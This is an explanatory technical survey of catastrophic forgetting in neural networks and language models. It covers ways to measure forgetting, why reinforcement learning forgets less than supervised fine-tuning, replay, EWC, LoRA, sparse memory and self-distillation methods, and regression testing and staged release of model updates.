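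Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt forgetting in 1990, in both small and larger networks. His networks also became worse at distinguishing trained items from new ones, which could make edge cases harder to detect.

### Measuring what a network has lost

The simplest measure compares accuracy on old tasks before and after an update. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) averages the drop in accuracy across the old tasks. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on one old task and from 60% to 58% on another, the average drop is 6 percentage points.

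When a system learns a sequence of T tasks, researchers often use backward transfer, which David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato introduced in 2017. Let R(j, i) be the accuracy on task i after the system has trained on task j. Then:

BWT = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σᵢ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i from 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, measured from just after the system learned each one to the end of training. Suppose a system learns three tasks. Its accuracy on the first falls from 90% to 70% by the end, while its accuracy on the second rises from 85% to 88%. Backward transfer is (−20 + 3) / 2, or −8.5 percentage points. A positive value would mean that later training had improved earlier skills on average.

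Both measures are averages, so they can miss regressions. If an update breaks 5% of the old answers and repairs a different 5%, the drop is zero. A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt brought back abilities that seemed lost. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to write out an answer, such as code or mathematics, while scores on tests with fixed answer options were fairly stable. The failure matters just as much to a user whether or not the skill is gone, but a skill that is still there may be easier to restore.

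### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Developers usually update a language model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, newer set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers from a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and rewards make the good ones more likely. These answers are called on-policy data because they come from the model's current behaviour.

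In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, trained dozens of versions with different settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between the new task and old ones. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old skills. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, started out more capable but faced the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

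To explain the difference, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best predictor was KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y and π(y) is the updated model's probability, the divergence is:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y) / π(y)]

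Suppose the original model gives each of two answers 50% of the time. If the updated model gives them 60% and 40% of the time, the divergence is 0.02. If it gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over inputs from the new task, so they could calculate it without data from old tasks.

They tested the idea most thoroughly in a small image network. It first learned to recognise both clothes and handwritten digits, and then trained only on digits. The digit task accepted any even number as the label for an even digit and any odd number for an odd digit, so many different ways of labelling the digits could get a perfect score. One supervised version taught the network to label every even digit 0, which is correct but may be far from what the network did before. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label, so the network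 could stay close to its earlier behaviour.

Across about 500 runs per method, KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The total change in the weights accounted for only 34%, and two more refined measures of weight change accounted for 58% each. A smaller change in the weights can cause more forgetting. In the two-weight network, the weights that lose the old skill, (0, 1), are closer to the starting point than those that keep it, (0, 2).

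Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct labels would change the digit network's outputs least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the labels deliberately and forgetting changed as predicted. The fit was weaker for language models, where KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

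### Why Chen and colleagues found a weaker link

Chen and colleagues also found, independently, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or a number puzzle. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama model on general knowledge using another model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on that task and lost 38.5 on others. With reinforcement learning, it gained 14.6 points and lost none on the others.

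But when they compared KL divergence with forgetting, the correlation was only 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve, which can follow the data more closely, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

Much of the gap seems to come from combining different tasks. The 0.52 correlation covers 18 results from two small models, three training methods and three new tasks. When calculated separately for each task from the same published figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for the other two. KL divergence ranges from 35 to 1,255 for the number puzzle and from 0.4 to 48 for general knowledge. The small Llama model lost no old skill when it learned the puzzle by reinforcement learning, with a KL divergence of 71, but it lost 26 points when it learned instruction following by imitating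 another model, with a KL divergence of 61.

However, each of those correlations rests on only six results and mostly reflects the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Within supervised fine-tuning, a higher divergence can come with a smaller loss. On general knowledge, the small Llama model lost 35 points at a divergence of 39 but 29 points at a divergence of 48. KL divergence may distinguish gentle updates from rough ones without reliably ranking the rough ones. Chen and colleagues also estimated it from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

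The two-weight network gives a more basic reason to expect exceptions. The weights (0, 1) and (0, 2) give exactly the same answer to the new example, so anything calculated from outputs on the new task must be the same for both, even though only one has lost the old skill. The link that Shenfeld and colleagues found therefore cannot hold for all networks. They say they do not have an explanation for why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

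Measuring the shift on old tasks does give a guarantee. *TMS* (2026) proves that, when scores run from 0 to 1, the average score on old tasks cannot change by more than the average of √(2 × KL) on those tasks. A KL divergence of 0.02 on every old input limits the change to 0.2, but at 0.5 the limit is 1, which is the full range of scores and so rules nothing out. The measurement also requires inputs from the skills the developer wants to protect, which are hard to collect if the skills are rare.

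### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) supports the original finding. In its tests, supervised fine-tuning moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and caused clear forgetting, while reinforcement learning moved the model little and caused little forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested two language models on two sets of documents. With invented news, KL divergence correlated positively with forgetting (0.22 to 0.54), but with biomedical papers, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation was based on only six results, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

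Some apparent counterexamples to the link between KL divergence and forgetting test something else. In *CRAFT* (2026), tasks with more KL divergence caused less forgetting, but the method gives larger changes less weight when merging them into the shared part of the system. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL divergence tracked forgetting with training by random variation and selection, but not with reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning case, a penalty kept KL divergence low and the old skill stayed stable, so there was little forgetting to predict.

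Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a more direct conflict with *RL's Razor*. Their reinforcement-learning model moved further from the original than their supervised model did, but kept more of its old skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (small components of the network) that the original used for science questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. But they calculated KL divergence on old tasks and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so this isn't a clean test of the claim in *RL's Razor*. They also studied only one original model.

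Joshi and colleagues raised a larger objection by questioning whether supervised fine-tuning is especially prone to forgetting. They reran experiments from both research groups with smaller training steps and fewer examples per step. Chen and colleagues had seen the 8-billion-weight Llama model lose 38.5 points in one case. For that case, Joshi and colleagues found settings that matched the gain from reinforcement learning with essentially no loss of old skills. On a tool-use task, gentler settings scored about 1 point lower on the new skill but preserved 9 more points on old ones. Developers normally choose settings by the new task's score alone, so they can miss a large loss of old skills that came with a small gain on the new one.

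This is good evidence that on-policy data are not necessary for keeping old skills. It is not much evidence against the role of KL divergence, because smaller steps may also keep a model's outputs close to where they started. The trade-off also remained. On US bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning could gain 23 points if it lost 10 elsewhere, but only 7 if the loss was limited to 2. Joshi and colleagues also looked for warning signs during training, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that separated disastrous runs from harmless ones, so developers still have to test the old skills.

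Human corrections to rare cases may be especially hard to learn without damaging old skills. They are off-policy almost by definition, since a person supplies an answer that the model did not give. Reinforcement learning needs the model to produce a good answer at least occasionally, and on a rare case it may never do so. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

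How much a model forgets also seems to depend on where its training answers come from. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model from Google, and the Gemma model forgot in more areas. The paper's explanation is that the answers suited the smaller Qwen model better. But the Gemma model had already had instruction training and the smaller Qwen model had not, so the Gemma model may have forgotten more because it had more skills to lose.

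### Are rare skills the first to go?

Recently acquired skills appear to be fragile. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compared how much each skill had improved in the last stage of a model's original training with how much later fine-tuning damaged it. Across four models, the correlations between the two were 0.56 to 0.98. Instruction following, mathematics and coding had improved most and suffered most. Both quantities include the model's score before fine-tuning, so random error in that score inflates the correlation, but many of the losses are too large for this error alone to explain. For example, one Qwen model's score on hard mathematics problems fell from 50% to 24% after it learned invented news.

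Safety behaviour mostly comes from the same late stage of training, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) lists it among the things fine-tuning can damage. Corrections made after release come even later, so each new batch could damage the previous one.

Rarity itself might make a skill fragile, because skills with little training behind them may clear their decision thresholds by smaller margins. Suppose a car brakes when a score is above zero, and it scores an ordinary pedestrian at 2.0 and a pedestrian in a carnival costume at 0.3. After an update that lowers both scores by 0.5, the car still brakes for the ordinary pedestrian but no longer brakes for the one in costume.

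Studies of image models have broadly similar findings. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva and colleagues (2019) recorded each time a network got a training image right and later got it wrong. Many images were never forgotten, and those forgotten most often tended to have unusual features or wrong labels. In *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020) trained networks on a sequence of tasks in which some kinds of object were much rarer than others, and found that the networks forgot the rare kinds particularly severely.

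Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) helps explain why such losses would matter. He considers data with many small groups, some of which appear only once in training. A learner can't find a general pattern in one example, so it has to memorise that example to do well on later members of the group. It also can't reliably tell a rare but valid example from a mistake, so it may do best by memorising some mistakes too.

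The earlier example had 1,000 equally common kinds of hard case. If the system forgot only the kinds it had seen exactly once, its failure rate after 1,000 cases would double from 37% to 74%. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image models later in 2020. Accuracy on new images fell more when they removed the examples the models had memorised most than when they removed the same number at random.

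In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) found that image, speech and language models also gradually forgot memorised details of examples they had not seen recently. A system is, by definition, unlikely to see a rare case again soon. Together these results make it likely that updates damage rare skills more than common ones, but most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. The question remains open for language models, because Shenfeld, Chen, Joshi and their colleagues all scored old skills by benchmark and did not sort them by rarity.

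### Losing the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Another two-weight network illustrates one cause. Its output is w₂ × max(0, w₁x), where the unit max(0, w₁x) is zero whenever w₁x is negative. If an update pushes w₁ below zero, the output is zero for every positive input. Small changes to either weight then don't change the output, so the gradient is zero and training on positive inputs cannot repair the unit. A large network can lose many units this way.

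Dohare and colleagues showed how serious this can become in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two new kinds of object apart. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

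Continual backpropagation, the proposed remedy, regularly resets a very small share of the units that contribute least to the output. Each reset unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the reset doesn't add noise. The method kept networks learning well throughout the long series.

Continual backpropagation could be risky for rare cases, though, because it aims to keep a network able to learn rather than to preserve what it has learned. It judges a unit by a running average of its contribution, so a unit that responds only to a police officer's raised hand would look almost useless between funeral processions.

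Later work suggests that resetting whole units is not always the best approach. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle and colleagues, 2024) found several separate causes and got good results by combining two standard techniques, one that keeps the network's internal signals at a steady scale and one that keeps its weights small. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found that resetting individual weights worked in a wider range of networks than resetting units.

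It is unclear how soon a deployed system would run into this problem. A system that updated every two hours, as Cursor Tab does, would reach its 2,000th update in less than six months. But most of those updates would be small adjustments to the same job, whereas each of Dohare's tasks involved new kinds of objects. A developer can avoid the problem by periodically training a new model on all the data, but this is expensive.

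### Collapse when a system learns without answers

Human corrections are expensive, so some researchers have tried test-time adaptation, in which a model adapts to new conditions using only the unlabelled data it receives during use. A common method trains the model to be more confident in its own predictions. If fog leads a model to assign an image a 60% probability of showing a dog and a 40% probability of showing a wolf, the update raises the probability of "dog", whether or not that is right.

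This often helps at first, because a decent model's best guess is usually correct. But giving the same answer to every image with complete confidence is a degenerate solution to the method. Small errors can also compound, since each wrong guess becomes the training signal for the next update.

In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on long streams of images in which the type and severity of distortion changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. A deliberately simple alternative, which adapted as usual but returned to its original weights at regular intervals, did as well as or better than all of them.

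In *The Entropy Enigma* (2024), Press and colleagues traced the two phases inside the network. Early updates moved its representations of the new images closer to those of the training images, which raised accuracy. Later updates moved them far away, and accuracy fell. In *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2024), Hoang and colleagues found that errors could build up even when the same conditions kept returning. Their method checks for signs of drift towards collapse and adapts more cautiously when it finds them.

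Resetting works because the original model is a known safe point. If a system also learns from people, resetting to the original weights would erase every correction since release, so the developer would have to choose a later version and check that it was sound.

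## Updating the weights with less forgetting, and checking the update

Once a human has corrected a rare case, for example by labelling a recording of a police officer's raised hand "stop", the developer could fine-tune the model on it, but this can worsen its performance on tasks it already handled. Researchers have reduced this forgetting by mixing old data into the training, protecting important weights, storing what is newly learned in separate weights, training on the model's own answers, and letting parts of a model learn at different speeds. Some risk of regressions remains, so the developer has to check each update before releasing it.

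### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into new training, so the developer has to store the old data or train a second model to generate imitations of it, as Shin and colleagues proposed in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017). Replay also takes more computing time. If half of every batch is old examples, training on the same number of new ones takes twice as long.

Sometimes the old data are unavailable. A company that fine-tunes another company's model usually can't get the original training data, and privacy rules may require a developer to delete old records. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, also object that the amount of data to rehearse grows as a model gains experience. Language models go through several stages of training, so the developer would need to rehearse data from each one.

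A random sample of old data will probably miss many rare cases. Suppose one kind of hard case appears 100 times in a log of a million examples, and the developer keeps a random 1,000 examples for replay. The sample has about a 90% chance of containing none of those cases. The developer can avoid this by keeping every human correction, which adds little to the replay data because there are so few of them. But a model that trains repeatedly on so few examples may memorise them.

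### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects old skills without using old data during the update. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). Training minimises this loss:

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new data, wᵢ is the current value of weight i, and wᵢ* is its value before the update. Fᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection.

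Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, the developer runs the model on old examples before the update and measures how steeply the log probability of its output changes with weight i. Fᵢ is the average of the squared slopes. Suppose λ is 1, and F is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another. Moving the first weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0125. Training therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on the old skills. The method requires storing two extra numbers for every weight in the model.

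EWC treats each weight separately, which can rule out good solutions. In the earlier two-weight network, F is 1 for both weights, so EWC works just like the simple penalty on movement and has the same trade-off. A penalty that accounted for how the two weights work together would restrict only their sum, and training would reach (0, 2), which gets both answers right. But that penalty needs a value for each pair of weights, and a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, far too many to store.

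EWC may also give rare skills very little protection, because Fᵢ is an average over old examples. Suppose one weight has a squared slope of 1 on rare cases that make up 1 in 10,000 examples, and no effect on anything else. Its Fᵢ is 0.0001. A weight with a squared slope of 0.01 on every example has an Fᵢ of 0.01, so it gets 100 times as much protection. The developer could give rare cases more influence in the average, but this would only help with rare cases already in the data.

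Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on sequences of ten Atari games. A single network learned to play several of them without losing its ability to play the earlier ones, but it did not match the scores of ten separate networks.

### A decade of monthly updates

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, compared replay and EWC over a much longer sequence. They sorted web pages from May 2013 to July 2024 into 114 monthly batches, trained language models on the first batch, and then updated them once for each of the other 113. Their largest models had 3 billion weights and, in the longer runs, trained on 110 billion tokens at the start and about 2.9 billion in each update.

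The alternative was to retrain from scratch roughly every two years on all the data available by then. The seven resulting models took 1.16 trillion training tokens in total, compared with 440 billion for a continually updated model.

Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table compares the 3-billion-weight models with a model trained from scratch on data from the whole period. "Older months" averages each version's results on months before its latest update, and "current month" covers the month whose data it was just trained on.

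| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 8.5% worse | 1.1% better |
| EWC | 5.7% worse | 1.1% worse |
| Replay, equal shares from every month so far | 0.1% worse | 4.5% worse |
| Replay, half new and half old | 0.7% worse | 0.7% worse |
| Half new and half old, with smaller training steps over time | 0.2% better | 1.6% worse |
| Retraining about every two years | 0.3% better | 3.8% worse |

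Replay clearly worked better than EWC. Giving every month an equal share of the training data preserved old knowledge but left little new data to learn from. By the last update, less than 1% of the data came from the current month. Splitting the data evenly between new and old was a better compromise. Li and colleagues also penalised the KL divergence between each month's model and the previous one, but with their settings this made almost no difference to forgetting.

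The best replay methods roughly matched periodic retraining on older months and did better on the current month, with 2.6 times less computing. This saving depends on how often the developer would otherwise retrain. By the end, each continually updated model had been trained on 440 billion tokens, twice as many as the last retrained model. When Li and colleagues limited the continual run to the same 220 billion, half-and-half replay was 2.4% worse on older months and 4.3% worse on the current one. So continual updating works well as a replacement for repeated retraining, but a developer who needs only one up-to-date model would do better to train it from scratch.

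Replay can also preserve knowledge that is no longer useful. Half-and-half replay improved predictions of the documentation for NumPy, a programming library older than the first batch of data. Perplexity went from 5.5% worse than the fully retrained model to 2.9% worse. For PyTorch, a library released in 2016, perplexity went from 2% better to 2% worse, because many of the old pages predated the library. Similarly, replaying a correction about a junction that has since been rebuilt could do harm.

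*TiC-LM* tests 113 updates, an unusually long series, but a system that updated every two hours, like Cursor Tab, would make that many in under ten days. If each update destroyed 0.1% of the remaining old skills, about 11% would be gone by the end of the series. At 1% per update, 68% would be gone. The benchmark measures perplexity on average text, so a model could forget many rare facts without much change in its score.

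### Putting new lessons in separate weights

A developer can also keep the old weights fixed and store new learning in additional ones. Progressive networks (Rusu et al., 2016) add a new network for each task and connect it to the frozen earlier ones. This prevents the old networks from forgetting, but the system grows with every task and requires the current task to be identified.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, add far fewer weights. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA instead. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many.

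Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so a bad update is easy to undo. But while the adapter is in place, it affects every input, so old skills can still suffer. Switching it on only for raised hands would prevent this, but the system would first have to recognise a raised hand. The small size of adapters also limits how much they can learn. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports that LoRA adapters generally learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less.

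Sparse memory fine-tuning makes the separation much finer. In a language model of about 1.3 billion weights, Lin and colleagues replaced one layer with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up the 128 slots whose keys best match the input and combines their contents. So in principle, an update can change the slots for one fact without changing the rest.

The difficulty is choosing the slots. Many of those that a new fact uses also serve general purposes such as grammar, and Lin and colleagues found that training all of them still caused forgetting. They therefore ranked slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

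score = (slot's share of lookups for the new fact) × ln[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, however often the new fact uses it. A slot that takes 0.5% of the lookups and appears in three of the batches scores 0.005 × ln(1,001/4), or about 0.028. The update trains the 500 highest-scoring slots, which hold about 0.05% of the numbers in the table.

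Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using paraphrases of each fact. They then measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. The score fell by 89% after training all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which taught the model the new facts at least as well. In another test, the model learned from 1,824 passages in sequence. The methods led to similar scores on the new material, but the model again forgot much less with sparse memory fine-tuning.

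Part of the sparse method's advantage over LoRA came from the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. Lin and colleagues used the optimiser that best suited each method. When they gave LoRA the simpler one used for sparse updates, its strongest run lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score, but it scored 0.58 on the new facts, compared with over 0.7 for the sparse method. The sparse method still had the better trade-off, but the 71% figure overstates how much LoRA must forget.

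This is good evidence for something like repeat cases, because the model learned statements and then answered questions about them. Some facts were obscure, such as the name of the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp*, but Lin and colleagues didn't break down the results by rarity. They also didn't test whether the method works for skills such as coding, which may not fit into a few hundred slots.

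Developers may be able to add memory slots to a model after it has been trained. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to existing language models and again found rapid learning with minimal forgetting. In the same tests, training all the weights produced limited learning and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

### Training on the model's own answers

Training a model on its own answers tends to cause less forgetting than training it on off-policy data such as human corrections. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which uses human corrections to guide training on the model's own answers. The same model acts as both a student, which sees only the question, and a teacher, which also sees an expert's answer.

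The student first writes its own answer. At each token, the teacher calculates what it would have written next at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Suppose the question describes a police officer stopping traffic at a green light. The student gives "wait" a probability of 10%, while the teacher, having seen the expert's answer, gives it 80%. Training raises the student's probability of "wait" without making it copy the expert's wording. With x as the question and c as the expert's answer, the basic loss is:

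L = KL(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c)

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two distributions in the opposite order. They also made the teacher's weights a moving average of the student's, because training was unstable when the teacher changed as quickly as the student.

SDFT works only if the model can use a correction included in its input. In a test of choosing software tools, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when given an expert's answer. The model with the answer, which serves as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model's behaviour than a model trained directly on the experts' answers. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the directly trained model.

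Shenfeld and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-weight model separately on each of three new skills. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the change in old skills averaged over six standard benchmarks.

| New skill | Supervised fine-tuning: new / old | SDFT: new / old |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +34.1 / −12.1 | +38.1 / −1.0 |
| Tool use | +20.3 / −9.5 | +27.7 / −0.1 |
| Medical questions | +5.4 / −5.3 | +10.1 / −0.1 |

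SDFT did better on every measure in the table, although the averages include some losses. After the science training, the SDFT model's score for following instructions fell by 7.5 points, while its coding score rose by 3.1. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on all three skills in sequence. With SDFT, it kept each skill as it learned the next, while with supervised fine-tuning its earlier skills quickly declined. However, a deployed system would need far more than three updates.

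The comparison may exaggerate SDFT's advantage because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new skill. Joshi and colleagues found that this practice can make supervised fine-tuning look more destructive than it has to be. There is better evidence that training on the student's own answers helps. When Shenfeld and colleagues kept the same teacher but trained the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, the student did better than with ordinary supervised fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT. Earlier, in *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues had compared training methods with and without penalties for wrong answers, and found that whether the method was on-policy mattered for forgetting and that the penalties did not explain the difference.

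Theoretical work suggests that the main benefit of self-distillation may come over a series of tasks. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning when a model learns a single task. This seems to conflict with the gains of 4 to 7 points on single skills in the table, perhaps because real models do not meet the theory's assumptions.

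*iSDFT* (2026) argues that the original method still favours new learning too strongly, because it treats the teacher's behaviour as the complete solution. Its proposed variant trains the model towards a target that can stop short of the teacher's behaviour. This could help if a correction changes the teacher's behaviour more than the lesson requires.

SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took about four times as long, because the model had to write answers during training. It also needs a capable model. On science questions, a 3-billion-weight model did worse with SDFT than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 14-billion-weight model gained 7 points more with SDFT. The student sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even when it had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to teach large changes in behaviour, such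 as writing out long reasoning for the first time.

Another experiment tested whether the model could apply what it learned to questions it hadn't seen in training. The model learned about natural disasters from 2025, then answered indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. It got 98% right when trained with SDFT, compared with 80% with supervised fine-tuning. This is encouraging for repeat cases that look different from the original, but the experiment doesn't test new cases, because the questions depended on facts the model had learned.

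### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google researchers have tried changing the structure of the model instead of the training data. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. In an ordinary language model, the context changes with every token, while the weights don't change after release. The researchers add processes that run at speeds in between.

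The Hope prototype contains a chain of blocks that each update after a different number of tokens. Suppose one block updates every 100 tokens and another every 10,000. The fast block can learn a correction almost at once. If the correction overwrites something useful, the slow block may still contain it, and the fast block can partly recover it because training connects the two blocks' starting points.

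How well this protects rare lessons is unclear. The fast block may overwrite a correction before the slow block has learned it. The slow block adds up the changes from all 10,000 tokens, so one short correction may have little effect on it. The method would work better if the system marked important corrections or encountered them repeatedly.

Behrouz and colleagues adapted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. In three tests that introduced new categories over time, Hope classified text more accurately than EWC and other continual learning methods. Each test had 70 to 150 categories, and the categories across the tests included banking requests and topics of Wikipedia articles.

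In the most relevant test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written material online. When the ordinary model learned them in sequence, its translation scores were much lower than when it learned each language alone. Hope forgot less as Behrouz and colleagues added more levels, and with three extra levels it nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from learning the languages separately. Rare languages are closer to edge cases than most benchmark material, but the models learned only two in sequence.

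The benefit also varies by task. Behrouz and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a version with the multi-speed blocks from scratch, then tested how often each could find a long code hidden in 16,000 tokens of text. The ordinary version succeeded 40.8% of the time and the multi-speed version 42.4%. Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), presented the approach as a way to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting, but the published tests support only "mitigate".

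### When a successful repair makes the system worse

None of these methods has eliminated forgetting, and even a little forgetting can outweigh the benefit of a repair. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 runs and fails in 100 of them, all hard cases. An update repairs 80 of the 100 but breaks 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary runs. This adds about 100 new failures to the 20 that remain, so total failures rise from 100 to about 120.

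If the developer tests only the hard cases, the update looks excellent, because failures fall from 100 to 20. Testing 1,000 ordinary cases as well probably won't reveal the regressions, since there is about a 90% chance that none of those cases will break. The developer needs about 30,000 ordinary cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one regression.

The update reduces total failures only if it breaks fewer than about 1 in 12,500 ordinary runs. This limit gets stricter as hard cases get rarer. If only 10 runs in a million failed before the update and it repaired 8 of them, it would have to break fewer than about 1 in 125,000 ordinary runs.

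Failures also differ in how much harm they do. If each of the original 100 failures was a collision and each new one is an unnecessary stop, the update may be worth releasing. If one collision counts as much as ten stops, the total harm falls from the equivalent of 1,000 stops to about 300. The developer should decide how much each kind of failure counts before seeing the results, because otherwise it's easy to pick values that favour the update.

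### Research on regressions between versions

In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues studied regressions in image classifiers, which they call negative flips. Some flips come from chance differences in training, such as the random starting weights. They reduced flips by training the new model to match the old one, particularly on examples the old model got right. Combining several models also reduced flips, since the models' chance errors partly cancel out. However, running several models takes more computation, and copying the old model too closely can also copy its mistakes.

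Xie and colleagues found negative flips across a standard set of language tasks in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues worked with larger language models and trained an adapter to make an updated model more consistent with its predecessor. This reduced negative flips by up to 40% when moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

A regression can be especially harmful when a person supervises the system. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues pointed out that people learn when to trust a system and when to overrule it. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but introduces errors where people had learned to trust it, the person and the system together can do worse. For example, a safety driver who has seen a car handle hundreds of roundabouts may be slow to brake when an update breaks that skill. Bansal and colleagues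 proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the training loss, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test set is a collection of cases that every new version must pass. Developers can add each incident to it after correcting the system. They should also add variations that the system has not trained on, such as officers in different uniforms or in different weather.

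The set also needs cases where the new behaviour would be wrong. For example, in the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but all the test numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried numbers that weren't prime and found that neither version was good at the task, because the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". Similarly, a test for obeying police officers' hand signals should include pedestrians waving to friends.

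Repeated use makes a test set less reliable. Suppose a bad update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries 20 bad versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Fresh test cases reduce this risk, but rare cases are slow to collect.

A developer can find more regressions by running both versions on the same recorded inputs and having people review the differences. In the example of a million runs, the two versions give different results in the 80 repaired cases and the 100 broken ones. Reviewers may have to sort through many harmless differences too, but they don't have to check the whole million. The developer can also compare the versions in shadow mode, where the new version receives live inputs but doesn't control anything. Shadow mode cannot fully test a driverless car, though, because other road users react to the old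 version's driving.

In a staged release, developers then give the new version to a small share of users and expand to more if nothing goes wrong. The security company CrowdStrike skipped this step in July 2024, and a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. That fault was obvious within minutes, but rare regressions take much longer to find.

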